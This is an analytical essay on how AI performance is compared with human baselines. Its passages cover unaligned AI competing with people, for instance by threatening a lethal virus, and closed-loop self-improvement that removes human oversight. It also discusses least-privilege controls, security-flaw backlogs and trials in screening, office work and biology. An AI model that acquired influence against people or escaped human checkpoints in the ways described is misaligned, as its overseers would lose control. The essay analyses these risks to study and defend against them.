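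The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, so both players would win. Since this is impossible, the second player has no such strategy. But the proof does not show how the first player should play. Similarly, an equivalent strategy may exist for people even if they can't find it or carry it out.

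Christiano introduced the idea as an assumption for the sake of argument and described several ways it could fail. For example, people may care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does. If people devote only a third of their resources to long-term aims, an AI that has equal resources and devotes all of them starts with three times as much influence over the long run. Christiano considered this a one-time advantage that wouldn't keep growing. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, replied that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the future's potential value.

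In the discussion, Christiano added that people might themselves increase the influence of unaligned values. Some might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. Others might know how to align AI but put their effort into something else.

Dai mainly objected that people may not understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that lets people correct it will also defer to them when they are wrong, and an unaligned AI can take advantage of those mistakes. Christiano answered that people need not choose the strategy. Instead of telling their AI to start a car company, they could tell it to make money and keep them in control of the company and its profits. The AI would then work out the details, with as much knowledge of what is worth owning as an unaligned AI has.

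This would keep people competitive, but they would have to trust decisions they could not check. Dai suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow instructions when he argued that such an AI would be safe, and on broad ones when he argued that it could compete. Christiano denied this, saying he had always meant what people would want after reflection, including their wish to stay in control. The disagreement matters because building an AI that can interpret such a wish correctly would require solving much of the alignment problem first.

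Some AI strategies have no human equivalent, even when people have equal resources and equally good advice. An AI could threaten to release a lethal virus, and people could not make the same threat in return, because the virus would not harm software. They could threaten to destroy the AI's computers, but copies of it might survive elsewhere, so people have more to lose.

Narayanan and Kapoor would try to prevent the contest from starting. They rely partly on a rule from computer security called least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task requires. An AI that can read a company's accounts but cannot make payments will have difficulty building a fortune, whatever its goals. They would also put defences where the harm would occur. For example, email filters and safer browsers protect people from fraudulent messages no matter which AI wrote them.

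These measures would help even if nobody could tell which AI systems were loyal. Their weakness is that an AI often needs access to be useful. An assistant that can pay suppliers saves more time than one that can only draft the payments, so companies have a reason to grant more access each year.

### The human step

Loyal, up-to-date AI can still lose a race if it has to wait for people. Suppose AI does a fraction *p* of a job *s* times as fast as before and the rest takes as long as ever. The whole job then goes

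1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

times as fast. However fast the AI becomes, the result cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*). If people keep a tenth of the work for themselves, they can never do the job more than ten times as fast.

The example is a software project that used to take 100 hours, including 10 hours of checking. The table compares people who do all the checking, people who do a tenth of it and leave the rest to AI, and an AI that does everything.

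| | AI works 100 times as fast | AI works 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| People do all the checking | 10.9 hours | 10.1 hours |
| People do a tenth of the checking | 2.0 hours | 1.1 hours |
| AI does everything | 1 hour | 0.1 hours |

When the AI becomes ten times faster, people who do all the checking save less than an hour, while the AI working alone goes from 11 times their speed to about 100 times. The improvement widens the gap even though both sides have the same AI. This is an exception to the rising-baseline argument, and Narayanan and Kapoor allow for it when they set aside tasks that need great speed. The disagreement is over how many important tasks are like this.

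Narayanan thinks there are few such cases, because the outside world slows AI down too. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarizes his view to him. Products such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before they can improve. Developers must wait for data from those failures, and the public may not want to be part of the test. New medical treatments often need trials that last 10 to 15 years.

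Such delays make the human step matter much less. If the project above also needed 100 hours of outside testing that nobody could shorten, people with the faster AI would finish in about 110 hours and the AI alone in about 100. Leaving people out would save 9% of the time, and few organisations would give up control to save that little.

The AI Futures Project replies that the amount of testing needed is not fixed. Some teenagers can drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, while self-driving cars have taken two decades to develop. The group attributes the difference to teenagers learning more from the same experience, and expects AI to improve at this as it does at other things. That is plausible for driving, but a trial that checks whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years takes ten years, however clever the researchers are.

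The speed gap is therefore most worrying where software can test its own work without waiting for anything outside a computer, as in cyberattacks, financial trading and parts of AI research.

### More flaws than people can fix

Even when AI gives people the right answer in time, they may not be able to act on it. Software security shows this especially well, because fixing a flaw takes more than finding it. Somebody has to confirm the report, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. An attacker needs only working code that exploits the flaw. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write such code for a known flaw in the core of Windows.

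By early June 2026, the partners testing Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Fixes came much more slowly. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* described a critical review of Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

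The true share may be higher, since some reports were recent and the list may not have recorded every fix. But better detection can't solve a shortage of people to make fixes. If AI finds 300 flaws a week and maintainers fix 100, the backlog grows by 200 a week. An AI that finds twice as many would make it grow by 500 a week.

In *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, the technology site Clubic reports that the total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November and that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The exploited share has barely changed, so defenders face about twice as many exploited flaws as in 2025.

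Some institutions have kept up much better than others. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Microsoft can put thousands of engineers on the problem, while many widely used programs depend on a handful of volunteers, who may have the same AI but fewer working hours.

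The most serious test came on 21 October, when the makers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word leaked early, and many feared that people with AI would attack websites before they could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

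Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of mass attacks. People with AI found the flaws, and institutions responded fast enough to avoid the worst in those first days, partly by shutting visitors out. An organisation can do that for a day or two but not every week.

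Narayanan and Kapoor have long expected institutions to adopt AI slowly, and they see good reasons for it. For example, the medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, so a hospital that had waited for better evidence would have been right. Slow adoption also limits the damage that a bad or disloyal AI can do.

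But caution can do harm when people need AI for defence. A hospital can take two years to approve a diagnostic tool and be no worse off than before, but it may lose its patients' records if it takes that long to install a security fix. Criminals can use AI without waiting for approval. Individuals can also move faster than their institutions. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without formal approval from their hospitals. This speeds up adoption but bypasses the checks that justified the delay.

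### Self-improvement without people

The human step that slows people down may also keep them in control. Narayanan argued this in a September 2026 note on his Substack account, aisnakeoil, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own work it had automated. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify clearly, leaving them the essential but hard-to-define work in between. People would therefore remain a bottleneck, which he considers good. He argues that they don't have to approve every task as long as the whole process has enough points where they can oversee it.

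He makes an exception for what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI in a closed loop without people. He thinks this could break the balance between people and AI. This concession is important because all four weaknesses could then appear together. The laboratory would have each new model first, nobody outside could check whom it served, no human step would slow it down, and institutions would have less and less time to respond.

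Whether the loop would run away depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to some measure of capability. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed 20 points. If each adds 90% as much, the limit is 100. If each adds 10% more, the total reaches about 159 points after ten rounds and keeps growing without limit. Small changes in the ratio between one round's gain and the next can therefore make a large difference, and nobody can yet measure that ratio well. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that real loops lose something at each turn, which would make the first two cases more likely.

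Narayanan is not especially worried that the loop will produce superintelligence, because he thinks the main obstacles lie outside the laboratory. He notes that AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster. AI may even slow collective progress in research if researchers use similar models and end up with similar ideas. He worries that people would lose their chances to intervene if the loop closed, which could happen even if capability rose slowly.

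The human bottleneck protects people only if competitors keep it too, because a rival that removed its staff from the process could work much faster. Narayanan therefore wants regulators to focus on closed loops, which he considers more practical than limiting computing power or banning superintelligence. OpenAI takes a similar position in a statement he quotes, saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely.

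A rule would have to define the loop, which Narayanan's own keynote shows is difficult. At one extreme, an AI tries thousands of small changes to a model's design and keeps those that work, a process computer scientists have automated for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. Banning the first would outlaw ordinary engineering, but a ban that covered only the second might come too late. Requiring a person in the process would not be enough if that person approved everything without checking it.

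## Which baseline suits which decision

Finding out whether a person who checks an AI's work contributes anything requires measuring the results with and without that person. A full comparison needs three scores on the same task: P for people with their current tools, A for the new AI alone, and PA for people using the new AI.

A − P shows whether the AI could replace current practice. PA − P shows how much the AI helps people, and PA − A shows whether people still add anything to the AI.

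| | First job | Second job |
|---|---|---|
| P: people with present tools | 50 | 50 |
| A: AI alone | 60 | 60 |
| PA: people with the new AI | 70 | 55 |
| A − P | +10 | +10 |
| PA − P | +20 | +5 |
| PA − A | +10 | −5 |

The AI beats humans by 10 points on both jobs. On the first, the company should give its staff the AI, because the two together do better than either alone. On the second, staff who use the AI do worse than the AI by itself, so the company should either leave the job to the AI or change how staff use it. By reorganising how doctors consulted GPT-4, Everett and colleagues showed that such a change can work.

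A company that measured only P and A could not tell the two jobs apart. If it measured only P and PA, it would conclude that the AI helps on both jobs, but it would not learn that the AI scores higher without its staff on the second.

The scores also leave out cost. If each point is worth $1,000, the 10 points the staff add on the first job are worth $10,000, which is less than the $15,000 it costs to keep them.

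### Replacing workers or helping them

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, compares AI with professionals on office work. Its 1,320 tasks come from people in 44 occupations with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task includes a written request, often with files attached, and the professional's finished work. On 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared this work with an AI's without being told which was which. They judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the professional's or better 47.6% of the time.

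That result compares A with P. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by using the AI. An average task takes a professional 404 minutes and takes GPT-5 about 4.5, so the AI alone is 90 times as fast. But a professional needs about 109 minutes to review the AI's work, and GPT-5's work was good enough only 39% of the time. Someone who tries the AI once, and does the whole task again if the result is not good enough, will need on average

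4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. Asking the AI again until it succeeds raises this to 1.39 times. With the older GPT-4o, a single try would have made the professional slower.

The 90-fold figure is relevant to a firm that would send out the AI's work unchecked. Its clients would get worse work than a professional's on up to 61% of tasks. Graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries, or up to about 2% of all its entries, as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis. A firm that wants a professional to check the work should expect a figure closer to 1.12-fold.

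That lower figure is a calculation, since Patwardhan and colleagues did not observe professionals using the AI. It is probably too low, because someone who rejects a draft can often keep parts of it. The calculation also leaves out the time people spend checking work done without AI. But even if every draft were good enough, a professional who spent 109 minutes checking each one would work only about 3.6 times as fast as without AI.

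GDPval's score for AI alone also depends partly on human help. Each request gives the full context, which a professional had to work out and write down. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. An employer who replaces a worker with AI still needs somebody to write the detailed requests.

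This may be one reason why AI's success on GDPval has not made professionals redundant. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with the professionals soon after the test came out, but the economic effects remained muted. A researcher at Epoch tried AI on three tasks from his own organisation, and it failed all of them. For one task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article and revised it in response to about forty comments, but he still preferred to start from scratch. In effect, he found that PA was below P for that task.

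In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models Epoch had tested on its real work tasks met its standard for an employee. This is one small organisation judging its own kind of work, and the researcher in the earlier test was judging a possible replacement for himself. Even so, an employer learns more from a trial like this than from GDPval, because P is the work of its own staff.

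Rankings of AI models help even less with this decision. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* rates Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,866 on GDPval tasks and Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1,857. Under the standard rating formula, a 9-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. The ratings may help a firm choose between the two AIs, but they don't show whether either is better than the firm's staff.

### Adopting AI in breast screening

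For a hospital, P should be the care that patients get now. In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that Germany requires this double reading. An AI that beats one radiologist might therefore still be worse than current practice.

The choice of P has changed the result. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a review of studies in which AI and radiologists read the same images. AI had a 0.87 chance of rating a random image with cancer as more suspicious than a random one without, compared with 0.81 for the radiologists. But when researchers compared AI with the readings radiologists had made during real screening, the two performed about equally well.

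The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,915 women to double reading, its baseline, or to reading with AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. The AI also advised the radiologists on each image.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each image without AI. False alarms did not rise significantly, and the radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do. They might have found even more cancers if two radiologists had still read every image.

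Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. A fall in interval cancers, those found between screenings, is a better sign of benefit. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that these were 12% less common in the AI group. The difference could be due to chance, but MASAI's designers set out to show only that AI would not increase interval cancers.

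MASAI gives strong evidence that a programme with double reading should consider AI. It cannot show whether the programme still needs radiologists, because a radiologist read every image in both groups and nobody measured the AI alone (A). The ScreenTrustCAD trial measured all three scores on the same women. The table sets the number of cancers found by double reading at 100.

| | Cancers found | 95% confidence interval |
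|---|---|---|
| P: two radiologists | 100 | |
| A: AI alone | 98 | 93 to 104 |
| PA: one radiologist and AI | 104 | 100 to 109 |

Both alternatives met the trial's test for being no worse than double reading by more than a set margin. The radiologist seems to add about 6 cancers to every 98 that the AI finds alone, but the intervals overlap, so the true contribution could be smaller. Two radiologists with AI as a third reader did better than two without it. A programme with plenty of radiologists might choose that arrangement. One with a severe shortage has more reason to consider AI alone, but it would need to know how many cancers the AI finds and how many false alarms it raises.

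Current practice also differs between countries. In South Korea's national programme, the AI-STREAM study compared a single radiologist with and without AI, and AI raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average effect for the three trials but advises against using it, because the trials addressed different questions. A hospital should instead use the result from its own country's practice, such as AI-STREAM in South Korea or MASAI in Sweden.

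### Judging the risk of misuse

A government that fears AI could help people make biological weapons mainly needs to know PA − P for people who could not already make them. These people have internet access, so P should measure what they can do with it.

An expert baseline can hide the risk that AI helps novices do dangerous things. Suppose 1% of novices can complete a dangerous procedure with the internet and 5% can with AI, while 60% of experts can do it unaided. Novices with AI are still far worse than experts, but five times as many novices can now complete the procedure.

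*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial with the right baseline. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model a reverse genetics workflow, the kind of work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned them either to use the internet or to have access to leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

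The researchers made it fairly easy for AI to help. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Even so, AI made no significant difference to how many people completed a core set of the tasks.

This result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, and it shows why testers should not rely on written biology exams alone. An AI may answer questions about an experiment correctly without being able to get a beginner through it. But the trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect if few people complete the work. For example, if 5 of 76 people succeeded without AI, about 15 of 77 would have to succeed with it for the difference to be clearly significant, so the trial would probably miss a doubling of successes. The models are also more than a year old.

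Testers in future trials will have to decide which tools count as current. If they compare each new model only with the one before, every release may look harmless. But ten releases that each raise the success rate by 10% would together multiply it by about 2.6. Testers can avoid missing this cumulative increase by keeping one group that has the internet but no AI, even after most people have stopped working that way.

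Where AI can do the harm by itself, testers need to measure A as well as PA − P. This applies to tests of hacking ability, because an AI can break into a computer without a person carrying out each step.

### Judging the automation of AI research

A removal test measures how far a laboratory has automated its research by estimating how much progress would slow if the laboratory lost its people, or its AI. Outsiders cannot easily judge this from the share of code that AI writes, because the remaining work may be essential.

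Ajeya Cotra defines three milestones on the blog Planned Obsolescence. AI reaches adequacy when research could continue without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when research would go faster without people. Her own threshold for "full automation" of AI research is that firing all the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%.

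The invented figures below show a laboratory passing each milestone, with its current pace of research always set at 100.

| | People and AI | AI alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 5 | 60 |
| Parity | 100 | 45 | 40 |
| Cotra's "full automation" | 100 | 76 | 20 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 105 | 5 |

The losses from removing people and from removing AI can add up to more than 100%, because people and AI make each other more productive. In Cotra's farming example, giving up machines would probably cut harvests by well over 90%, but giving up people would cut them by 100%, so tractors have not reached adequacy even though they are enormously useful.

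"People alone" here means people without any AI, which is a lower baseline than P for a laboratory whose staff already use AI. The AI Futures Project uses the same baseline for its Automated Coder, the AI that a company would keep if it had to choose between AI and its software engineers. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) requires this AI to be as productive alone as human coders with no AI, while using at most 5% of the company's computing power.

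In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that this milestone would arrive when AI makes coders about 20 times as fast as they are without it. If AI alone is then only as fast as coders alone, coders using AI are also about 20 times as fast as AI alone. Taken literally, this means that a company that fired its coders that day would lose about 95% of its coding speed, although the *AI Futures Model* describes such an AI as able to replace the entire coding staff.

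*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the group's next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly as the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This raises the human baseline from the company's own staff to the best in the world, but again does not measure PA − A.

The *AI Futures Model* says that this AI would make all human researchers obsolete, but the comparison doesn't establish that. The claim could still be true, because a company could run many copies of an AI as good as its best researcher, and ordinary researchers might have little to add. Testing this would require measuring how people and AI perform together.

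The available evidence covers only the half of a removal test in which the AI is taken away. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They infer that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. If so, Anthropic without its AI would move at about 59% of its current pace, and AI would reach parity there once it could sustain at least that pace without people.

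Nobody has measured how much research AI could keep going on its own. When she wrote, Cotra thought research would stop within weeks if AI agents replaced everybody, though she would not have been shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy. Lifland and colleagues expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress much. They base this largely on how much AI already speeds up research, which shows how useful it is to people but is only indirect evidence of what it could do without them.

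A laboratory could try a small version of the missing test by leaving one project to AI for a month. The result would probably overstate what AI can do alone, because the project would start with a plan that people had made. Taking AI away from a team for a month could understate what people can do alone, since people who have come to depend on AI may do worse than they would have before they had it.

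The sign of PA − A matters a great deal to a regulator. While it is positive, people still add something to what AI does alone, so a laboratory has its own reasons to keep them involved. Once it turns negative, a rule that keeps people in the process will slow the laboratory down, and the regulator should expect pressure to weaken the rule.

### Testing people and AI together

Most AI tests measure only A. In a 2025 position paper, which *UpBench* (2025) summarises, the economists Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson proposed that researchers use "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. Chess players already used "centaur" for a person playing with an engine.

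Centaur evaluations can show whether people understand an AI's answers and how much it improves their work, which a test of the AI alone cannot. They might also change what developers build. A developer whose product is judged on PA has a reason to make an AI that explains its answers and indicates when it is uncertain, even if neither raises the AI's score when it works alone. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) also argues for joint testing and holds that the practical difficulties can be overcome.

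The main objection to a joint score is that it can hide what the AI can do alone. Suppose people score 70 with either of two AIs, but one AI scores 30 by itself and the other scores 70. A buyer might consider the two AIs equal, but someone worried about losing control of AI would not, because the second can do the job without help.

The choice of tasks can also decide the result in advance. *CentaurEval* (2025), a coding test, requires tasks that people and AI do best together, and each must include something the leading coding agents cannot do. This is a sensible way to compare how well different AIs work with people. But people are bound to add something to tasks that meet this requirement, so the test cannot show how often they do so in ordinary programming. The tasks will also stop meeting the requirement as coding agents improve.

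Reporting P, A and PA together would answer the objection about hidden ability, but PA takes much longer to measure than A. A laboratory can run a new model through thousands of questions in a day, while the novices worked at the bench for eight weeks and the MASAI trial enrolled more than 100,000 women. The newest models will therefore usually have a score for A but not for PA. Developers could publish A when they release a model and add PA when trials finish, but many decisions about the model will come before then.
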